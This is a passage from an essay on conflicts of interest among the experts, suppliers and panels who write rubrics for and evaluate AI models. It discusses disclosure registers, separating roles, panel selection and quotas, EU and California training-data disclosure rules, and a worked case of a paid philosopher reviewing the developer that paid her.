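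Hagendorff and Meding know of these side effects and still want researchers to disclose their ties. That seems right, because nobody can act on a conflict they don't know about. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, recommends involving an outside third party and giving people time to deliberate. An AI developer could keep a register of contributors' interests and have someone other than the project manager read it. If the developer later learned that a physician owned shares in a firm her rubrics favoured, it could find those rubrics, remove them and retrain the model. The register would contain sensitive information, and the breach at Mercor shows that hackers can obtain contributors' records.

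### Separating the roles

Separation removes the incentive to bias a judgment, so it doesn't rely on readers to correct for bias. The standard example is auditing. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, failed to correct or expose profits overstated by hundreds of millions of dollars. Many accounting firms sold consulting to the companies they audited, and by 2000 this often brought in more than the audits. A 2002 law barred American auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, count this separation among the policy responses to conflicts of interest, but they find that virtually all such policies rely on disclosure. An auditor has a reason to avoid offending a client that also buys consulting, though Enron's collapse doesn't prove that consulting fees caused the bad audits.

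In AI, the same rule would stop a supplier from ranking models it had helped to train, and a contributor from testing a model on subjects for which she had written rubrics. It would also catch some honest mistakes. Epstein wrote all the questions and answer keys himself. His key on rheumatic fever relied on a 2017 source that a 2020 guideline had replaced, and 19 of the 28 models agreed with the newer guideline. His full disclosure did not prevent this error. He plans to have two other general practitioners review the keys, and wants a separate body to hold the hidden questions.

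Separating people doesn't keep the questions secret, because testing a model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers. Epstein tested three Claude models through an ordinary subscription that gave him no control over data collection, so he can no longer guarantee that Anthropic won't train on his 112 hidden questions.

Developers could pay into a neutral fund that chose the reviewers and set their fees, so a critic of one developer would not depend on that company for her next contract. If five developers paid equal shares and one left in anger, the fund would lose only a fifth of its budget. The fund would be less independent on questions where all five had the same interest, such as whether the law should restrict AI. The cigarette makers' joint fund, for example, mostly paid for research unrelated to the harm from tobacco. A compulsory levy would stop developers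 from threatening to leave, but someone would still have to appoint the people who ran the fund.

Ownership rules could limit a customer's stake in a supplier. Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes, but Google still planned to stop using Scale because it was worried about who could see its information. A useful rule would control who can see other customers' orders, bar the owner's executives from the supplier's board, and let an outside auditor check compliance. Strict rules might drive developers to hire their own teams, as xAI did, and outsiders would then see even less of the work.

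### When every expert has a tie

Separation can leave too few qualified people. Among the AI ethics researchers Abdalla and Abdalla studied, excluding everyone with direct company funding would leave 14 of the 33 whose funding was known. Excluding everyone with any company tie would leave one of the 33 whose wider ties were known.

A narrower rule that excluded only people who had taken money from the company under review in the past two years would keep more of the expertise. Under the Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards for clinical guidelines, doctors with conflicts of interest should make up no more than a minority of a panel. An expert with a conflict could also explain the facts to a panel and leave before it votes.

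Experts with opposing interests may still leave some faults unreported. A reviewer paid by Google will probably look hard for faults in OpenAI's model, and one paid by OpenAI will probably do the same with Google's, but neither has much reason to raise a fault that both companies share.

### Choosing a fair panel

Rules on panel composition address the risk that a developer, deliberately or not, picks people who already agree with it. Random selection prevents this, but a small random panel can miss a whole group. If 5% of the public belongs to a religious minority, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of its members, compared with 0.6% for a panel of 100.

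A quota guarantees the minority a seat, but on a panel of 20 it leaves one person to represent everyone in the group, including those who disagree with her. Combining characteristics also quickly produces too many quotas to fill. Two sexes, four age bands, five regions and three levels of education make 120 combinations, more than a panel of 100 could fill. Organisers usually match each characteristic separately, which can produce a panel with the right number of older people and the right number of women but hardly any older women.

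Both methods depend on who accepts. If 10,000 people are invited and 3% accept, those 300 volunteers are probably more interested in the subject than the rest. Paying participants, providing childcare and holding evening sessions would bring in some of the others.

Requiring credentials makes it even harder to recruit a representative group. If a country had 600 palliative care doctors and 12 of them used a wheelchair, a developer that wanted three wheelchair users among its experts would repeatedly recruit from the same 12 people. The developer can mostly avoid this conflict between expertise and representation by having doctors chosen for their knowledge answer factual questions and a separate panel drawn by lottery decide what the model should do.

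The wording of a question can cancel the benefit of choosing panel members carefully. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" To answer the first, panel members have to guess the developer's view, so it hardly matters whether they resemble the public.

Outsiders can check a panel's makeup only if the developer publishes it. In 2022 OpenAI published results from a voluntary survey of its InstructGPT contractors. Nineteen of roughly 40 responded, of whom 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. A detailed table would give outsiders more information but could expose individuals. If a panel of 30 doctors on assisted dying included one Muslim woman over 60, her colleagues would recognise her, and campaigners might too. A developer could reduce this risk by reporting each characteristic separately and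 merging groups of fewer than five, but critics could then miss gaps such as a lack of older women.

### What the law makes developers publish

The European Union and California both require some developers to describe their training data, but neither wrote its rules mainly with paid contributors in mind.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. Developers must complete the Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), which begins with details of the developer, the model, and the type and overall size of the training data, before they put a model on the EU market.

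A physician's demonstration is clearly content used for training, and a set of demonstrations from a supplier would probably count as a private dataset obtained from a third party. The status of rubrics is less certain, because a judging model may apply the rubric and pass on only a score, so the model in training never receives the text. A developer could then argue that the rubric isn't content used for training, even though it determines which answers the model learns to give.

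California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a "high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of a generative AI system. The law counts fine-tuning as training. The summary must include the "sources or owners of the datasets", the types of labels in them, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law therefore seems to cover purchased demonstrations and preference comparisons, but a short general description may satisfy it.

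Neither law requires developers to publish contributors' pay, instructions or outside interests. The EU rules aim largely to help copyright holders find out whether developers have used their work, and a contributor who has sold her work has usually given up her copyright claim. A parent reading the summary could learn that a model was trained on medical data from a supplier, but not that a shareholder in a video consultation company wrote the rubric.

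Developers' voluntary disclosure is uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and OpenAI has said it uses its version, the Model Spec, to guide raters. OpenAI also gave the number of clinicians who worked on ChatGPT's mental health answers and described what they did. Leading developers don't disclose how much of the judging they leave to models. Journalists revealed xAI's instructions to its tutors, and most publicly available pay figures come from suppliers' advertisements, workers and the press.

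### A philosopher with two jobs

Suppose a philosopher earns $80,000 a year at a university. A developer pays her another $16,000, through a supplier, to write 80 rubrics on euthanasia. A newspaper then asks her to review the same developer's ethics.

Suppose a developer hires an expert to write rubrics on assisted dying, and she has long argued that it is often permissible. She could easily build that view into the points she assigns, even though it isn't a financial conflict and the developer may have hired her because she knows the arguments so well. She might give 5 points to an answer that explains how a patient qualifies under the law and 1 point to an answer that asks whether anyone has treated the patient's pain or depression. A palliative care doctor might reverse those scores. The developer should have such a doctor review the rubrics, along with someone who opposes assisted dying,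 and hire other people to write the test. A panel drawn by lottery could decide whether the model should ever recommend a choice.

The newspaper review is a harder problem. If her contract forbids her to name the developer, she can't disclose the payment and should turn the review down. If the supplier never told her who the developer was, she should ask before accepting, and decline if it won't answer. If she is free to speak, the statement beside her article could read:

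"Between January and April this company paid me $16,000, a fifth of my university salary, to write rubrics on euthanasia. It told me to reward answers that take no side. I am not allowed to describe the rubrics themselves. The company did not see this article. I hope to work for it again."

The most useful part of her disclosure may be her hope of more work, because it tells readers what she could lose. Readers still can't see any criticism she left out. She might also praise the company more freely now that readers have been warned, or attack it unfairly to prove her independence.

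It would be better for the newspaper to ask someone else to write the review. Plenty of philosophers can criticise a developer's published rules, so the editor would lose little. Far fewer know both the ethics of euthanasia and the law in several countries, so the developer would lose more by replacing her.

She would have a good reason to write if she had seen something that outsiders couldn't. Suppose the developer had told her to reward answers that mention the cost of continued treatment, and one of its largest customers was a health insurer. The public would need to hear about that from her, however much the company had paid her. She should present the piece as an account of her own work rather than an independent review, and show the editor the instructions.
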